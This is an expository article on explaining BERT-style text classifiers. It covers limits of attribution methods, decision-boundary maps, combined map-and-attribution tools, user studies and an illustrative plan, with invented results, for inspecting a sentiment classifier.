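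Tests of faithfulness can themselves be biased. Many remove the highest-scoring words and measure how much the prediction changes, which favours methods that also work by removing words. Shapley-based methods did consistently well in the 2025 study of attention, but part of their lead may come from the tests if they worked this way. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) shows that when a test blurs words according to their scores, a method can do better simply because its scores leave more of the text intact. The study corrects for this by keeping the same amount of information for every method.

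*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that both main approaches, gradients and masking, fall short in principle. Gradients describe the effect of tiny changes to the input, while people want to know what happens when a whole word changes. Masking changes whole words, but it produces inputs unlike the training data, such as "I do this movie". An odd prediction for such an input may reveal little about how the classifier classifies normal sentences.

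### What a score can't guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline's prediction. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

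Suppose someone uses the score to decide between two hypotheses about a model, such as whether increasing an input raises or lowers the output. For any decision rule based only on the score, the theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The two terms are the rule's worst-case success rates when the first hypothesis is true and when the second is true. Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for each, which already reaches the limit. The theorem assumes that the model could be any function in a rich class, and neural networks satisfy this assumption.

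For example, with one input and a baseline of 0, the integrated gradients score is *f*(*x*) − *f*(0). The functions *f*(*x*) = *x* and *f*(*x*) = 3*x* − 2*x*² are both 0 at the baseline and 1 at *x* = 1, so the input has a score of 1 in both. But a small increase in *x* from 1 raises the first function and lowers the second. The score measures only the total change from the baseline, so it doesn't show how the output would respond to a further change in *x*.

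The proof is for continuous inputs, and Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. It therefore applies to integrated gradients on embeddings but not directly to words that are either present or absent. Two invented classifiers show that the underlying problem still occurs with such words.

| Version of the text | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
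| Neither word | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Either word alone | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Both words | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Both words have a Shapley value of 0.10 in both classifiers, but deleting one of them from the complete text lowers the probability to 0.50 in A and raises it to 0.90 in B. Someone who deletes a word with a positive Shapley value to lower the probability could therefore raise it instead.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five datasets of tables and three of images, but none of text. They used ten neural networks for each dataset. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test of whether the output would rise or fall or whether it depended on a given input. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method beat guessing by much on images.

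They advise defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. This can be laborious for images: they calculate that detecting whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark could take about 20,000 runs, even for a model whose output changes fairly slowly. Many questions about text are far easier to answer. Deleting the web address and running the classifier once more shows whether the address affects this prediction, without any attribution method. The probability rises from 0.55 to 0.90.

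### How defenders reply

Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement between methods is mostly not an error. They say every method depends on some choice about what absence means, what to compare the input with, which path to follow, which altered inputs to consider or how to pass relevance through the network, so asking which of two methods is correct is usually the wrong question. They propose a ten-item checklist so that researchers at least state their choices. The four rows of scores for the example sentence support this view, since they differ only in how they weight the same eight probabilities. But this is a better defence of the calculations than of the way people use them, because users generally expect that removing a highlighted word would change the prediction, and not every method measures that.

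Another possible defence is that the theorem covers the worst case, and training may never produce such awkward functions. Bilodeau and colleagues addressed this by testing networks trained in the ordinary way, and the results were poor. The defence is stronger for text, because gradient length found planted tokens in BERT almost perfectly. But it holds only for methods and settings that have passed a comparable test, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline failed one.

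A more constructive reply is to score groups of words. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores can fail even for very simple functions if the inputs are correlated, and that group scores can avoid the problem. In the example, "not like" can count as one part. Its Shapley value is 0.25, the average of 0.40 (from 0.50 to 0.90) and 0.10 (from 0.45 to 0.55). The address gets −0.20, so the total is still 0.05, but "like" no longer has a puzzling negative score of its own. However, a person or program has to choose the groups first, and few phrases are as obvious as "not like".

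## Using maps and attributions together

Researchers have combined maps with attributions because a map doesn't show which words matter and an attribution doesn't show how many texts are affected. They have mapped attributions instead of texts, used the decision boundary to improve an attribution, and built tools that let users go from a map to single texts.

### Mapping the attributions

A classifier may recognise two pictures of the digit 2 by the same strokes, even if the pictures differ in almost every pixel. *ShapDBM* (Watkin, Archambault and Telea, 2026) therefore uses t-SNE to arrange images by the Shapley values of their pixels. For the background, it uses the same inverse map as DBM, NNInv, which turns each position back into an image.

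Watkin and colleagues compared these maps with ordinary ones on three sets of images. Their map accuracy is the share of images whose dot lies on the colour of the predicted category, the same comparison as Q_data.

| Images | Classifier accuracy | Map accuracy, ordinary layout | Map accuracy, Shapley layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.3% | 25.3% | 85.4% |
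| CIFAR-4 (four categories of photographs) | 89.9% | 49.4% | 44.4% |

The improvement is large on SVHN, where the ordinary map was too fragmented to use. On CIFAR-4 the Shapley layout separated the categories more clearly, but the background got worse, so clear clusters don't guarantee a correct background. Most of the aeroplanes form a visible cluster, for example, but the map recovers only 16% of them, often because the background there has the colour for ships.

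The clusters are also partly circular, like DeepView's at a small lambda, because the Shapley values already contain the prediction.

The images that NNInv generates from the Shapley layout look less like the originals than those from the ordinary layout. A classifier's output for a blurred image that resembles nothing in the data isn't very informative about how it classifies real images. Watkin and colleagues therefore seem too generous when they call the difference an advantage because the map then shows how the classifier behaves further from the data.

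Computing the Shapley values took about 21 hours for SVHN, which has almost 100,000 images. A subset of 10,000 took about three hours and gave a map accuracy of 86.2%, so the full run was hardly worth the extra 18 hours or so.

The SVHN map did lead to a useful discovery. The digits 3 and 7 each had several separate regions, and opening the images showed that some regions contained bright digits on dark backgrounds and others dark digits on bright backgrounds. Watkin and colleagues then trained a network on images in which a filter had reduced these two digits to their edges. Accuracy rose by 1.3 percentage points, twice the gain that Rauber and colleagues had reported from filtering all ten digits. But if only the 3s and 7s among the test images were filtered too, the filtering itself revealed that an image was one of those two digits, which nobody would know before classifying a new image.

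Lapuschkin and colleagues had already grouped attributions in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019). They used relevance propagation to produce a heat map for each image, then clustered the heat maps. For a classifier that recognised horses, one cluster showed relevance concentrated on a source tag in the corner, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. They confirmed the shortcut by pasting the tag onto a picture of a car, which the classifier then labelled as a horse. This approach can find groups of predictions with the same cause without a coloured background.

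*SLISEMAP* (Björklund, Mäkelä and Puolamäki, 2023) builds the explanations and the layout together. Every item *i* gets a position on the plane and a simple model *g*ᵢ, such as a weighted sum of its features. The program adjusts both to minimise

Σᵢ Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ · loss(*g*ᵢ(*x*ⱼ), *f*(*x*ⱼ))

where *f* is the classifier and the weight *W*ᵢⱼ is larger the closer items *i* and *j* are on the plane. Each simple model thus has to imitate the classifier for its neighbours too, which brings items together if the same simple rule explains them. SLIPMAP, a faster successor from 2024, fits the simple models only at a limited number of prototype positions instead of at every item.

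### What this would look like for BERT

Unlike pixels, words don't have fixed positions. "Not" may be the fourth token in one review and the twelfth in another, so two lists of token scores can't be compared entry by entry. One solution is a vector with an entry for each word in the vocabulary, holding the word's score if it occurs in the review and zero otherwise. Reviews that the classifier classifies as negative because of "boring" would then lie close together, but those with "dull" would form a separate group because the vector treats synonyms as unrelated.

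A simpler option is to score the 768 numbers in the CLS vector with Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models. Suppose the head is linear, there are two categories and *w*ₖ is the weight of number *k* in the difference between their scores. The distance between two texts *x* and *y* in a layout of these values is then

√( Σ *w*ₖ² (*x*ₖ − *y*ₖ)² )

This is ordinary straight-line distance after stretching each axis by its weight, so it takes almost no time to compute.

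Suppose CLS vectors had only two numbers, with weights 2 and 0.5. Text A is (1, 0) and text B is (0, 4). Both score 2, so DeepView at λ = 0 would put them at the same point. Their Shapley values are 2.83 apart, because each text gets its score from a different number. Text C, at (1, 1), scores 2.5, but its Shapley values are only 0.5 away from A's. A map based on Shapley values would emphasise what the head uses while separating texts that reach the same score in different ways. This is only a proposal, since Watkin and colleagues tested only images.

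SLISEMAP would be less useful on CLS vectors if the classifier head were linear. A single weighted sum would then explain the head's score for every text, leaving no basis for separating the texts. SLISEMAP's simple models would have to use words as features instead.

### A baseline on the boundary

A point on the decision boundary that a map shows can also serve as the baseline, the neutral starting point that integrated gradients needs. Morasso and colleagues argue that the best baseline is a point where both categories have a probability of 0.5, and that it should resemble the data and lie as close as possible to the input. If the baseline is far from the input, the path between them may cross the boundary several times, and the score then mixes the effects of several parts of the boundary.

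Their search starts from an item and picks a random training example from the opposite category. It moves the item towards this example by a fraction equal to the difference between the current probability and 0.5, so an item at 0.9 first moves 40% of the way. It repeats this with new examples until the probability reaches 0.5, taking smaller steps over time if necessary. The user then picks the closest of the boundary points found.

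Morasso and colleagues compared these points with DeepView maps of four artificial datasets. On three of them, including simulated brain images with 5,290 numbers each, the points fell in the white area between the categories. This agreement is weak evidence because DeepView's distance measure uses the predictions, so it tends to put points with a probability of 0.5 between the two groups anyway.

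In the fourth dataset, the two categories form interlocking spirals. DeepView misplaced the boundary between them, while SplineCAM, an exact method, matched the search. The spirals have only two dimensions, so the error can't come from reducing the number of dimensions. DeepView's straight-line shortcut is a likely cause, since a line between two points on one spiral arm can cross the other arm.

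With the closest boundary point as baseline, all the attributions in the examples were positive, which Morasso and colleagues consider an advantage. For a linear head, this has an awkward consequence. If the classifier gives the predicted category a probability of *p*, number *k* of the CLS vector has the score

(*p* − 0.5) · *w*ₖ² / Σⱼ *w*ⱼ²

The scores depend on the text only through *p*. With two numbers and weights of 3 and 4, the first number always gets 36% of the credit and the second 64%. Two reviews with a probability of 0.9 therefore have identical scores, even if one prediction comes entirely from the first number and the other entirely from the second. The signs are easy to read because the method has removed all evidence against the prediction.

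Scores for words wouldn't follow this formula, because the encoder makes the boundary curved. Morasso and colleagues used only synthetic data without text, so that case hasn't been tested. For BERT, a boundary baseline would also be a list of token vectors that probably don't match any words. A real review from a pale part of the map would be easier to interpret.

### From overview to single texts

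Text tools usually combine global and local explanation by letting the user click from one to the other. EBBE-Text, the tool by Delaforge and colleagues, draws the decision boundary as a straight vertical line and places texts with more certain predictions further from it. To arrange the texts vertically, the tool projects each text's vector onto the boundary, links nearby vectors in a graph and splits the graph into neighbourhoods. The user chooses a neighbourhood, selects a text and follows a chain of similar texts across the line.

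In one case, a network had classified a product review as negative although its label was positive. A similar review nearby was mostly favourable but ended with the complaint that the product had never arrived. The network gave that complaint high attention weights. When Delaforge and colleagues deleted it, the prediction became positive. They also found that about half of the misclassified reviews in this neighbourhood had a wrong label or were hard even for people to label.

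In another case, a GPT-2 model classified news headlines as real or fake. It misclassified 702 real headlines as fake but only two fake ones as real. The misclassified headlines were fairly close to the boundary, while many correctly detected fake ones were much further away. Delaforge and colleagues concluded that the boundary should move towards the fake side. A table of errors would have shown the imbalance, but the distances also suggest that simply changing the threshold could correct much of it.

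*Visual Analytics for Fine-grained Text Classification Models and Datasets* (Battogtokh, Xing and colleagues, 2024) presents SemLa, a program designed for tasks with dozens of similar categories. SemLa places BERT's vectors on a plane and writes words onto the map. If a word is frequent enough and the texts containing it occupy a small enough area, the word appears at the centre of that area. A reader can see what a neighbourhood is about before opening any text.

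For a selected text, SemLa stacks each word's scores from several attribution methods in one bar, which shows where the methods disagree. It also shows the closest text with the same label beside a contrasting text from another category, and links related words across the three texts.

Battogtokh and colleagues used SemLa on a BERT model that sorts bank customers' questions into 77 categories. The most frequent confusion was between requests for a spare card and questions about charges for topping up by card. The word "card" appeared in 66% of the texts in these two categories, and the explanations of the errors linked it to the wrong category. The researchers concluded that the model relies too heavily on "card" when it predicts the top-up category. But this confusion occurred only three times among 3,080 test questions, and the researchers didn't check what happens without the word.

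In a second dataset, the model confused questions about vaccines with requests to cancel a reservation. All the misclassified questions mentioned Cuba, and many of the cancellation requests named other countries. The country names plausibly caused the confusion, and one could test this in a minute by replacing "Cuba" with a word that isn't a country.

### Adding up word scores over many texts

A global view doesn't have to be a map. Ventura, Greco and colleagues (2022), in *Trusting deep learning natural-language models via local and global explanations*, explain single predictions and then add up the results for each word. Their method clusters the words of a text by their vectors in BERT's last four layers and deletes one cluster at a time. If the probability is *p* before the deletion and *q* after it, the cluster's influence is *s*/(1 + |*s*|), where

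*s* = (*p* − *q*) · (*p*/*q* + *q*/*p*)

The influence lies between −1 and 1. In the example with the web address, deleting "not" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.55 to 0.15, which gives an influence of 0.61. Deleting the address raises the probability to 0.90, which gives an influence of −0.44.

For the global view, the method takes the most influential cluster in each text and adds its influence to the total of every word in it. For each category, it divides these totals by the number of texts predicted to be in that category, then subtracts the word's average for the other categories. In a test on a fine-tuned BERT and 400 film reviews, "book" scored 0.07 for the negative category, the same as "worst" and slightly more than "awful". Ventura and colleagues found that reviewers often compared a film unfavourably with the book it was based on. They call the association a bias.

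The scores don't prove that "book" itself matters, because each word gets full credit for its whole cluster. For example, "film" has a total of 0.60 for positive reviews and 0.25 for negative ones, so its score for the positive category is 0.35, twice that of "great". Its score is probably high because it appears often and in the same clusters as words of praise. The same could be true of "book" and words of complaint.

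Ventura and colleagues also compared their explanations with LIME and SHAP by deleting about 20% of the words in each film review. The probability of the original prediction fell by 71 percentage points with their method, 59 with SHAP and 48 with LIME. This test favours their method because it searches for a group of words whose joint deletion has a large effect. Their advantage in speed is easier to accept, since an explanation took 38 seconds on one processor, compared with 304 for LIME and 484 for SHAP.

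### Concepts behind uncertain predictions

The classifier is uncertain about the texts in a map's pale areas for different reasons. *Conceptualizing Uncertainty* (Roberts, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) separates these reasons using concepts, which are recurring patterns that a program extracts from a network's internal vectors.

Their method runs the classifier several times with random connections switched off and measures the entropy of the averaged predictions. It divides the inputs into a certain and an uncertain group, and then approximates the table of internal vectors **A** as

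**A** ≈ **W** **V**ᵀ

with no negative numbers in **W** or **V**. Each column of **V** is a concept, and **W** records how strongly each piece of input activates it. Finally, the program varies the concepts to find out which have the most influence on whether an input counts as uncertain.

In a test on images, this helped to separate causes of uncertainty. The task was to find images spoiled by noise or blur among pictures of unfamiliar objects. Ranking by concept had an average AUC of 88.4%, compared with 79.9% for ranking by total uncertainty.

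They also fine-tuned BERT to predict people's occupations from short biographies. Among uncertain predictions of "physician", the most important concept highlighted female pronouns and phrases such as "sleep medicine specialist". Its correlation with gender was 0.3, the highest of any concept. When they removed the concept, the classifier correctly classified many professors and chiropractors it had mislabelled as physicians.

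The effect on fairness was small. Equalized odds, a measure of whether error rates are the same for men and women, improved by 0.0027. Correcting every false "physician" prediction would have improved it by only 0.0069, so the intervention achieved about 39% of that improvement. But a correlation of 0.3 between gender and the concept means gender accounts for only 9% of the concept's variation, and removing the concept also removes whatever else it represents. Removing other concepts of similar importance would have been a useful control.

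In 2024, Roberts promoted DeepView as a way to discover hidden bias. This later study finds signs of a bias in BERT, but it uses concepts and no map. The two approaches would be easy to combine by colouring each dot on the map by how strongly its text activates a concept.

### What people can do with these explanations

Tests with users have mostly measured whether people understand or like a display. In the study of EBBE-Text, 21 master's students answered 23 multiple-choice questions with four options each. They did best at comparing neighbourhoods, with 90% correct, and worst at locating a text in the various layouts, with 64%. To locate a text, they had to judge distances between dots, as readers of a DeepView map must also do.

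The SemLa study relied on interviews with six language-processing experts, who helped shape the tool and rated it highly. Ventura and colleagues asked 108 people to rate the relevance of highlighted words in 20 texts. The ratings closely followed the method's influence scores, but the survey included only texts that the classifier had got right, so the results show that people find the explanations plausible when the classifier is correct.

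A stricter test is to have people predict the classifier's answer. *White Box & Black Box* (Ostermann, 2024) summarises such a test of InterroLang, a system that explains language models through dialogue. Participants preferred global information, such as common mistakes and accuracy figures, but word scores and written reasons were the most useful for predicting the model's answers.

People may thus prefer one kind of explanation and work better with another. However, the advantage of word scores comes partly from the design of the task. Participants saw the explanation for the same input whose classification they had to predict, and a highlighted insult largely reveals that a hate-speech detector flagged the text. Asking for predictions on altered texts would avoid this. The global information in the study also didn't include decision maps.

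None of these studies tests DeepView with users on text, so its value to people who inspect BERT classifiers is still a matter of judgement.

### An inspection plan for a sentiment classifier

Suppose a developer has fine-tuned BERT on long film reviews and has 25,000 labelled reviews that weren't used in training. The following plan uses a map to find a suspicious group of reviews, attributions to suggest a cause, and experiments to test that cause. The results are invented.

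1. Ask the map where the errors gather. The developer maps 2,000 of the reviews at λ = 1, so that the predictions don't affect the layout, and colours the dots by their true labels. In one cluster, the classifier calls 40 reviews negative, but 12 of them are positive. Elsewhere, only 8% of its negative predictions are wrong, which would give about three errors in a group of 40. The cluster also appears with other random seeds.

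2. Open the 12 errors, 12 correctly classified reviews from the same cluster and 12 errors from other parts of the map. The second group shows what is typical of the cluster, and the third what is typical of errors in general. Reading them also exposes wrong labels. Here the labels are right, and a word count shows that "book" occurs in 60% of the cluster's reviews but only 10% of the others.

3. Run attributions on these 36 reviews. The length of the gradient is a sensible first choice, because it was the most reliable method for finding planted words in BERT. LIME can add the direction of each word's effect. At 304 seconds per review it would take about three hours for the 36 reviews, but a week for all 2,000. In this case both methods rank "book" highly in most of the 12 errors. If they disagreed, the developer could still go on to the next step, because it doesn't depend on either.

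4. Change the texts. A cluster chosen for its many errors may be a coincidence, so this test needs reviews that weren't on the map. The developer takes 300 that mention a book and replaces the word with "play". This changes 21 predictions, 18 of them from negative to positive and three the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about 0.15% of the time. As a control, replacing "scene" with "moment" in 300 other reviews changes four predictions in one direction and five in the other.

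5. Check whether the word or the comparison is responsible. A sentence such as "the play was better" still compares the film with its source. If replacing "book" had changed nothing, the developer could delete the whole sentence instead, and delete a random sentence of similar length as a control. A large effect from the first deletion alone would suggest that the classifier reacts to the comparison, which may be a perfectly good reason to predict "negative".

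6. Retrain the classifier. The developer masks "book" in the training reviews and trains five models with different random seeds, alongside five on the original reviews. The classifier's error rate on unseen positive reviews that mention a book falls from 19% to 11%, while overall accuracy stays the same. Differences between seeds are only about two points, so the improvement is unlikely to be chance. If the errors had remained, the new models might have switched to a related word such as "novel", and the developer could repeat the word count on the remaining errors to find out.
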